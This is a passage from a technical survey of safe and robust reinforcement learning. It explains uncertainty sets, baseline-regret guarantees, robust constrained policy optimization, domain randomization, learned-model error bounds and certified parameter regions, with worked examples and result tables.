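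Removing 20% of the channels in one type of layer reduced the success rate on the shopping task to almost zero. Earlier work had found that similar compression does little harm when a model answers a single question. An agent takes many actions in sequence, and one early mistake can lead it into situations it cannot recover from.

Wang and colleagues extend the TRPO bound to this case. They apply the same random disturbance to the old and new policies, and let $m$ be the average certified gain and $v$ an upper bound on the variance of the true gain across disturbances. The update improves the disturbed policy with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

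$$m \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,v}.$$

For 95% confidence, the certified gain must be at least 4.4 standard deviations. Practical updates are unlikely to meet this condition because $m$ already subtracts TRPO's very large penalty.

The algorithm uses the theorem only as a guide. It adds Gaussian noise to the network during training, with less in the parts that are most sensitive to it. The noise is Gaussian because the disturbance that a deployed model will face is generally unknown. The resulting agents kept more of their performance under several kinds of disturbance, which is evidence for the training method but not for the guarantee.

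### What simulation can and cannot show

Simulation is useful for finding failures and their causes. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a simulated running robot trains for a million steps and then runs with its learned policy. After 200,000 more steps, the friction in its joints changes, and policies that do not adapt begin to perform worse. Nothing else in the environment changes, so the friction must be the cause. Such an experiment would be difficult with a real robot and unethical with a patient.

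A good result in simulation is weaker evidence, because the designer decides what can vary. Kwon and colleagues tested on unseen patients with different physiological parameters, but these patients followed the same equations as the training patients, and the filter's prediction model learned from the same simulator. They warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the predictions, and that real use would require clinical validation.

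Each policy was also tested on only nine unseen patients. Even if a policy had succeeded with all nine, and they were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 28%. Simulating more patients would lower this limit, but only for the population that the simulator generates.

A designer also cannot learn from simulation how likely each change is. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) compared two training methods in a grid world that represents planning problems such as inventory control. One method penalized variable returns, and the other rewarded randomness in the policy. Rewarding randomness led to better performance under shifts but worse performance in the original environment. Penalizing variable returns gave the better weighted average if the original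 environment received at least 37% of the weight. The choice therefore depends on how much a designer expects conditions to change.

Data from the real environment can fill some of these gaps, but collecting them exposes people and equipment to an untested policy. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, limit the damage a robot can do while it gathers them. They assume that a robot fresh from simulation will sometimes break its safety rule, and that the possible damage is proportional to the torque of its motors. The product of the violation rate $p$ and the torque limit $T$ must stay below a chosen ceiling:

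$$p\,T \le D_{\text{safe}}.$$

The robot starts with a torque limit below $D_{\text{safe}}$, so it stays under the ceiling even if it breaks the rule every time. After each batch of trials, the algorithm measures the violation rate and adds an allowance for the next changes to the policy and the torque limit. It then sets the new torque limit to $T = D_{\text{safe}}/p$, where $p$ is the measured rate plus the allowance. If the measured rate is 20% and the allowance is 5 points, the new limit is four times $D_{\text{safe}}$.

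This method measures violations in the environment where the robot works, so it doesn't need an accurate simulator, but it relies on a correct estimate of the possible damage at each torque. It also uses states from the previous batch to calculate its allowance for the next update. The updated policy may visit different states, so the true violation rate can still be higher than predicted.

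## Guarantees that cover a set of possible environments

A designer often knows roughly how the evaluation environment may differ from the training environment, but not which differences will occur. The designer can define a set of possible environments and look for a policy whose guarantee holds in all of them, or collect evidence about the real environment and guarantee only what that evidence supports.

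### Uncertainty sets and worst-case return

An uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ is a collection of transition functions that the designer believes includes the real one. A policy's worst-case return is its lowest expected return over the set:

$$J_{\mathcal{P}}(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_P(\pi).$$

A robust MDP is an MDP with a set of possible transition functions instead of a single one. In the two-state example, the set could contain every environment in which going right fails with a probability $\kappa$ between 0 and 0.2. A policy that always goes right and then up earns $1-\kappa$, so its worst-case return is 0.8.

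Most algorithms need the set to be rectangular, which means that the transitions of each state-action pair can vary independently of all the others. If $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of possible next-state distributions for one pair, the worst-case values then satisfy

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

Finding the minimum is a small, separate problem for each state-action pair. If $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains every distribution within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of an estimate, the solution moves $\epsilon$ of the probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. Value iteration and policy iteration still work with this extra step.

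Requiring the set to be rectangular can add environments that could never occur. Suppose a loose cable makes either "right" or "up" fail 6% of the time, but never both. Going right and then up earns 0.94 in both environments, which is better than the 0.9 from going left. A rectangular set also contains the environment where both actions fail 6% of the time, and there this policy earns $0.94^2 \approx 0.88$. An algorithm that maximizes the worst case would therefore choose left, even though left is worse in every environment that can occur.

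The designer can calculate the size of the set from data. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* does this with an inequality of the same form as the one in SPIBB's theorem. In SPIBB's 25-state gridworld, 20 visits to each state-action pair and 95% confidence allow a total variation distance of 0.79 from the estimate, so the set excludes very little. Reducing the distance to 0.05 takes about 5,000 visits to each pair. To also cover later changes in the environment, the designer has to add environments by judgement, and the confidence level does not apply to those.

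### Three aims that can conflict

A designer can try to raise the worst-case return, raise the average return over the possible environments, or beat the baseline policy in every environment. These aims can favour different policies. Suppose the baseline always goes right and then up, and the proposed replacement always goes left.

| Failure probability $\kappa$ | Baseline: right, then up | Replacement: left |
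|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The replacement raises the worst-case return from 0.8 to 0.9, but lowers the return by 0.05 if the real failure probability is 5%. Both policies have the same average return if all values of $\kappa$ from 0 to 20% are equally likely, and the baseline has a higher average if small values are more likely. A designer who insists on beating the baseline in every environment would reject the replacement, because it does worse whenever $\kappa$ is below 10%.

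If a policy is at least as good as the baseline in every environment, its worst-case and average returns are also at least as high. The reverse is not true, so a higher worst-case return does not guarantee an improvement in the environment that actually occurs.

### Comparing policies inside each environment

The method of robust baseline regret turns the previous section's joint comparison with the baseline $\pi_b$ into an objective:

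$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \big(J_P(\pi) - J_P(\pi_b)\big).$$

If the set contains the real environment, the solution is at least as good as the baseline there.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* illustrates the advantage with a process in which the designer knows one state's transitions exactly but not another's. In the known state, the new policy takes a better action than the baseline policy, which adds 1 to the return. Both policies act the same way in the uncertain state, which contributes either $-10$ or $+10$.

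| Return | Unfavourable environment | Favourable environment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −10 | 10 |
| Better policy | −9 | 11 |
| Gain | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a baseline policy has a return of $-10$ in one possible environment and $+10$ in the other, while a better policy has returns of $-9$ and $+11$. A test that evaluates the policies separately compares the better policy's worst case, $-9$, with the baseline's best case, $+10$, and rejects the better policy. Comparing them in the same environment gives a gain of 1 in both cases.

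As with a cost limit, the best policy under this objective may have to be random. In another of the paper's examples, one action gains 1 over the baseline in environment A and nothing in environment B, and a second action does the opposite. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected gain of 0.5 in both environments.

The joint comparison is NP-hard because finding the worst environment is already NP-hard, even for a fixed new policy. The paper proves this by a reduction from Boolean satisfiability, a classic hard problem in logic. Finding the worst environment for a single policy is easy in a rectangular set. The joint comparison, however, requires one environment in which the new policy does badly and the baseline does well, and the environment that is worst for the new policy may not be the best for the baseline.

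The problem becomes tractable if the designer knows the transitions of every action that the baseline takes. The baseline's return is then fixed, so maximizing the gain is the same as maximizing the new policy's worst-case return. The paper's approximate algorithm assumes this knowledge even when the designer lacks it, by setting the error for the baseline's actions to zero. The assumption is reasonable if the baseline generated the data, because its actions are then well recorded. It also works in the example with the uncertain state, where errors affect both policies equally.

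But the approximation can break the guarantee. Suppose the estimated failure probability in the two-state example is 15% and the true one is 5%. The algorithm treats the baseline's return as exactly 0.85, so it switches to going left for an apparent gain of 0.05, but the true return falls by 0.05.

The paper tests the approximation on a grid that represents customers using a website and on a problem of trading electricity with a battery. In the grid, a random policy collected the data, so the data did not favor the baseline's actions. The approximation still reliably improved on the baseline, on average over 40 runs, and its lead over the other methods was largest when data were scarce. Simply optimizing the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. In the battery problem, only the price movements were uncertain, and the approximation did best in most cases, though each result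 averages only five runs.

Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, describe cheaper methods for the case where the baseline's return is known. The cheapest subtracts a penalty from each reward:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,e(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the largest absolute reward and $e$ is the summed absolute error in the transition probabilities. The estimated return with these rewards is a lower bound on the true return. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, an error of only 0.01 subtracts 0.99, about as much as the largest possible reward. A robust MDP gives a lower bound that is at least as high for every policy, but it takes more computation.

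All these guarantees require the set to contain the real environment. In the two-state example, if the set only includes failure probabilities up to 2% and the true value is 5%, the guarantee does not apply.

### A performance difference bound for the worst case

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, extend the trust-region approach to worst-case returns. Let $P_\pi$ be the worst environment for the old policy $\pi$, and $P_{\pi'}$ the worst for the new policy $\pi'$. By definition, the old policy does at least as well in $P_{\pi'}$ as in $P_\pi$. Therefore

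$$J_{\mathcal{P}}(\pi') - J_{\mathcal{P}}(\pi) = J_{P_{\pi'}}(\pi') - J_{P_\pi}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{P_{\pi'}}(\pi') - J_{P_{\pi'}}(\pi).$$

The right-hand side compares two policies in a single environment, so the earlier bound with an average divergence applies:

$$J_{\mathcal{P}}(\pi') - J_{\mathcal{P}}(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\left[\bar A(s) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(\pi' \| \pi)[s]}\right].$$

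In the robust performance difference lemma, the visitation distribution $d^\pi$, the expected advantage $\bar A$ and its largest absolute value $\varepsilon$ are all defined under $P_{\pi'}$.

An algorithm cannot maximize this bound directly, because $P_{\pi'}$ depends on the new policy, which is not yet known. Sun and colleagues therefore use $P_\pi$, the worst environment for the current policy. The resulting surrogate is no longer a lower bound, because the update can change which environment is worst. Suppose an action can lead to state X or state Y, and the set of environments allows any probabilities for the two. Under the old policy, X has a value of 0.5 and Y has a value of 0.6, so the worst environment always leads to X. If an update lowers the value of Y to 0.3, the surrogate predicts no change, because the agent never reaches Y in the old worst environment. But the worst-case return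 falls from 0.5 to 0.3, because the worst environment now always leads to Y.

### Robust constrained policy optimization

Sun and colleagues' algorithm, robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO), combines the reward objective with a floor $d$ on the worst-case total of a second quantity, called utility. A cost limit can take this form if, for example, utility counts the steps without a collision. Each update has four steps:

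1. Search for the environment with the lowest return for the current policy, using gradient descent on the transition probabilities and returning to the uncertainty set after each step.
2. Estimate advantages in that environment and take a TRPO step.
3. Search separately for the environment with the lowest utility.
4. If the new policy breaks the estimated utility floor in that environment, move it to the nearest policy that meets the floor, as in PCPO.

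Sun and colleagues describe their theorem as a guarantee of worst-case improvement, but it only limits the loss. If the current policy meets the floor,

$$J_{\mathcal{P}}(\pi_{k+1}) - J_{\mathcal{P}}(\pi_k) \ge -\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{2\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the KL limit, and $M$ is the largest ratio between the current policy's visit frequencies for a state in any two environments of the set. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted loss is at least 200,000, but the return cannot exceed 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1. The bound is vacuous unless $\delta$ is below about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. Its proof uses only the size of the step, so the bound would also hold for a step of the same size in a harmful direction.

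The bound on utility has the same form with a slightly larger constant, and it also subtracts the error in finding the worst environment. In a small problem, the search can make this error negligible. With many states, RCPO describes the transitions with a limited number of parameters, and the theorem assumes that the search comes close enough to the true worst case. If the search misses a bad environment, the policy may appear to meet the required minimum utility but fall short of it in that environment. The practical version also replaces the surrogates and the KL divergence with linear and quadratic approximations.

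RCPO changes the policy directly instead of learning a Lagrange multiplier, partly because strong duality may fail under uncertainty. The earlier proof of a zero duality gap relied on mixing the visit frequencies of two policies. With an uncertainty set, a policy's visit frequencies depend on the environment, so a policy that gives the right mixture in one environment may not in another. The worst environment for reward can also differ from the worst environment for utility.

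In three small tasks, Sun and colleagues compared RCPO with PCPO, which did not account for the uncertainty, and with a robust method that had no utility floor. The tasks were betting on coin tosses, moving along a chain of 40 positions and crossing a frozen lake with holes. RCPO met the floor throughout training in all three. The other methods fell below it in the betting and lake tasks but met it on the chain, where it was easy to satisfy. In the betting task, RCPO's reward was close to that of the robust method without a floor, so meeting the floor sacrificed little reward.

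They also tested a neural-network version on the point-mass Gather task from the CPO experiments, with random noise added to the environment. It earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO and met its constraint. These results are better evidence for the algorithm than the theorem is, but they cover only the disturbances the researchers chose.

### Training on many environments

Domain randomization changes the simulator's settings, such as friction or mass, between training episodes and maximizes the average return. The designer has to know which settings may differ and have a simulator that can vary them. A policy with a high average return can still perform poorly in some environments.

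Monotonic robust policy optimization (MRPO; Jiang and colleagues, 2021) optimizes average and worst-case performance together. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared MRPO with domain randomization on six simulated robots, using six random seeds and testing each policy in 100 environments. The environments differed in density and friction, except for Reacher, where the arm's dimensions varied instead. The table shows the average return over all test runs and over the worst tenth. The version of domain randomization shown samples the settings from a normal distribution.

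| Robot | Randomization, all | MRPO, all | Randomization, worst tenth | MRPO, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 19.3 | 17.6 | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| Hopper | 1,993 | 1,940 | 593 | 678 |
| Half Cheetah | 2,420 | 2,652 | 1,957 | 2,523 |
| Humanoid | 72 | 100 | 9 | 35 |
| Ant | 2,475 | 2,295 | 2,133 | 2,187 |
| Walker | 1,145 | 1,268 | 380 | 515 |

MRPO did better in the worst tenth of runs on five robots, but its overall average was lower on three. Many of these differences are uncertain. For Hopper, the standard deviation of MRPO's worst-tenth score across seeds was 641, almost as large as the score itself.

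The method of You et al. lets the user choose how much weight bad environments receive. If $x$ is the share of environments in which the policy does worse, the weight is $(k+1)(1-x)^k$. Setting $k=0$ gives the plain average, and $k=21$ puts about 90% of the weight on the worst tenth. When given the distribution of environments and trained with the $k$ that matches each measure, the method beat MRPO's average score on all six robots and MRPO's worst-tenth score on five. However, it divides the possible settings into blocks and tests the policy in each one, so the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of settings. With ten levels per setting, two settings give 100 blocks and six give a million.

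### Perturbing recorded transitions

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does not need an adjustable simulator. Its uncertainty set limits the optimal transport cost, which is the least average cost of moving probability from the training environment's next states to those of another environment. This works even if the simulator is deterministic. In that case, even a tiny change in the next state would make the KL divergence infinite and the total variation 1.

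Queeney and colleagues prove that the worst environment in this set has the same effect as shifting each observed next state by a suitable amount, so the agent can collect ordinary data in one environment. One neural network then learns shifts that lower the estimated return, and another learns shifts that raise the estimated cost. If a joint moved 10 degrees, a 2% shift changes the recorded movement to 9.8 or 10.2 degrees. The agent uses the shifted data only to calculate values, so the shifts never endanger a real robot during training.

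The researchers tested the methods on five control tasks with limits on expected cost, training five policies per method. The next table gives the share of tests in which a policy met its cost limit, and the average reward and cost in the test environments relative to standard safe training.

| Training method | Limit met | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
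| Transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary replaces 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, wrong setting varied | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Domain randomization earned the most reward, but it had trained on half of the test environments. When the setting varied in training was different from the one changed in the tests, domain randomization met the limit barely more often than standard training. Training with an adversary that sometimes replaced the agent's action with a harmful one gave similar safety to transport perturbations, but the harmful actions made the training itself less safe.

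The perturbations usually lowered the reward in the original environment, even though the average over the test environments rose slightly. The designer also has to choose the size of the shifts and how to measure them. In these experiments, the shifts averaged 2%. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, and it assumes that the networks find the worst permitted shifts.

### Measuring the error of a learned model

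Instead of assuming a set, an algorithm can measure how far a learned model of the environment differs from the real one. Delgrange and colleagues do this with a world model, a neural network that predicts rewards and a compressed description of the next state. Let $L_R$ be its average error in predicting rewards and $L_P$ its average error in predicting next states, both on data from the current policy. If an update gains $\hat g$ in the model, the gain in the real environment is at least $\hat g - \zeta$, with

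$$\zeta = \bar T\left(\frac{L_R}{\gamma} + K L_P\right)\left(\frac{D}{1-\gamma D} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\bar T$ is the average episode length, $D$ is the largest importance ratio between the new and old policies, and $K$ limits how much the model's values can differ between similar compressed states.

The bound requires $D$ to be below $1/\gamma$. An importance ratio of $D$ at every step can make a situation $D^t$ times as likely after $t$ steps, while discounting multiplies its weight by $\gamma^t$. The sum of $(\gamma D)^t$ over all steps is finite only if $\gamma D < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, no action's probability may rise by a factor of more than about 1.01. PPO's common upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio would satisfy the condition only for $\gamma$ below 0.83.

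Even within this limit, the model must be very accurate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $D = 1.005$ and episodes of 100 steps, an average reward error of 0.001 alone makes $\zeta$ about 30. A smaller policy change helps only a little, since $\zeta$ is still about 20 when the policy doesn't change at all. The theorem also assumes that the model's predictions change smoothly between similar states.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, subtracts the prediction errors from the advantages in PPO's clipped objective. Clipping does not enforce the ratio limit that the theorem requires, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiments. In a small maze built to test the method, PPO learned the same compressed description for two cells that required different actions, and its return was about 4.8. DeepSPI distinguished the cells and achieved a return of about 8. It also improved on PPO's overall scores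 across 57 Atari games in which the previous action sometimes repeated at random. A version that updated its policy only on the world model's predictions had a lower median score than the standard methods, although the theorem describes this use most directly.

DeepSPI measures the model against the environment that produced the latest data. If the environment then changes, $L_R$ and $L_P$ do not reflect the change until the agent collects new data.

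### Estimating returns with data from the target environment

*Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell, 2021) uses recorded transitions from the target environment to correct a simulator. For each transition, it estimates $u$, the probability of the next state in the target environment divided by its probability in the simulator. This ratio is the environment's factor in the trajectory formula from the first section.

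They estimate the ratio of two distributions $p$ and $q$ from samples by finding the function $g$ that maximizes the average of $\ln g$ under $p$ minus the average of $g$ under $q$. The solution is $g = p/q$. They do this once for triples $(s,a,s')$ and once for pairs $(s,a)$. Dividing the first ratio by the second removes differences in how often each data set contains a state and action, and leaves $u$.

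The simulator can then run any new policy, and weighting each run's return by the product of the ratios along the run corrects it for the target environment. As with importance weights for policies, this product becomes unreliable in long runs. In one of Katdare and colleagues' tests, a move succeeds 70% of the time in the simulator and 90% of the time in the target. Each successful move has a ratio of $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.29$, so a run of 20 successes gets a weight of about 152. Errors in the estimated ratios also multiply. By the theorem, the error of each ratio shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, and the error of the estimated return can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

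The method doesn't make the policy more cautious, so it doesn't directly reduce ordinary performance. However, some policy must collect data in the target environment. The simulator must also be able to produce every transition that occurs there. If a real robot can tip over and the simulated one can't, the simulated runs will contain no falls to reweight. Katdare and colleagues also applied the method to a real robotic arm with seven joints, using data collected remotely.

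### Certifying a region of policy parameters

An agent that adapts to a new environment may no longer behave safely if it later returns to the old one. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) certifies a region of network parameters before the adaptation starts. The designer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe in a state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state.

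The algorithm looks for the largest box around the current parameters in which the network's most likely action is always safe. It passes ranges of parameter values through the network to bound the action probabilities. If a state has $m$ safe actions, the algorithm requires their total probability to exceed $m/(m+1)$. At least one of them then has a probability above $1/(m+1)$, while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most likely action is safe. PPO then trains the policy in the new environment, and after each step the algorithm moves any parameter that has left the box back to its edge.

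The guarantee requires a finite list of states, at least one safe action in each, an original policy that already passes the test, and a deployed agent that always takes its most likely action. It covers safety in the old environment but not hazards that exist only in the new one, and it doesn't ensure a good return in either.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on a frozen lake whose holes moved and on a grid where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. They compared it with unrestricted PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. They averaged the results over ten runs.

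| | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake: PPO | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Lake: EWC | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Lake: SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Apples: PPO | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Apples: EWC | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Apples: SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On the lake, the certificate prevented a severe loss of safety without reducing the reward in the new task. In the task with apples, SafeAdapt's reward in the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted PPO, although every episode remained safe. On a larger lake of 64 cells, SafeAdapt also did slightly worse in the new task because the box limited how far it could adapt.

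If the old environment has changed by the time the agent returns, the labels may be wrong. For example, a hole in a new place can make a certified action unsafe. The labelling rule can also leave the agent with no safe action in slippery environments, where every action near a hole may have some chance of leading into it.

### Environments that drift

An environment can also change gradually while a policy is in use. For this case, Chandak and colleagues (2020) proposed estimating how a policy would have performed in each past period and extrapolating the trend, assuming that performance changes smoothly over time. A new policy replaces the baseline only if a statistical test on the forecast supports the change.

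Suppose the reward for the warehouse robot's narrow aisle falls by 0.1 each week, from 2.0 in the first week to 1.1 in the tenth, while the wide aisle always gives 1. The narrow aisle averages 1.55 over the ten weeks, so a test that pools all the data strongly favours it. If the trend continues, the narrow aisle will give 1.0 in week 11 and 0.9 in week 12, when the wide aisle becomes better.

The designer must know what kind of trend to expect and have data from enough periods to estimate it, but doesn't need to list possible environments. Splitting the data by period leaves fewer runs for each estimate, so the test may keep the baseline even when a better policy is available. A sudden change violates the assumed trend, such as when a new shelf blocks the narrow aisle in week 11, which can't be predicted from the earlier trend.
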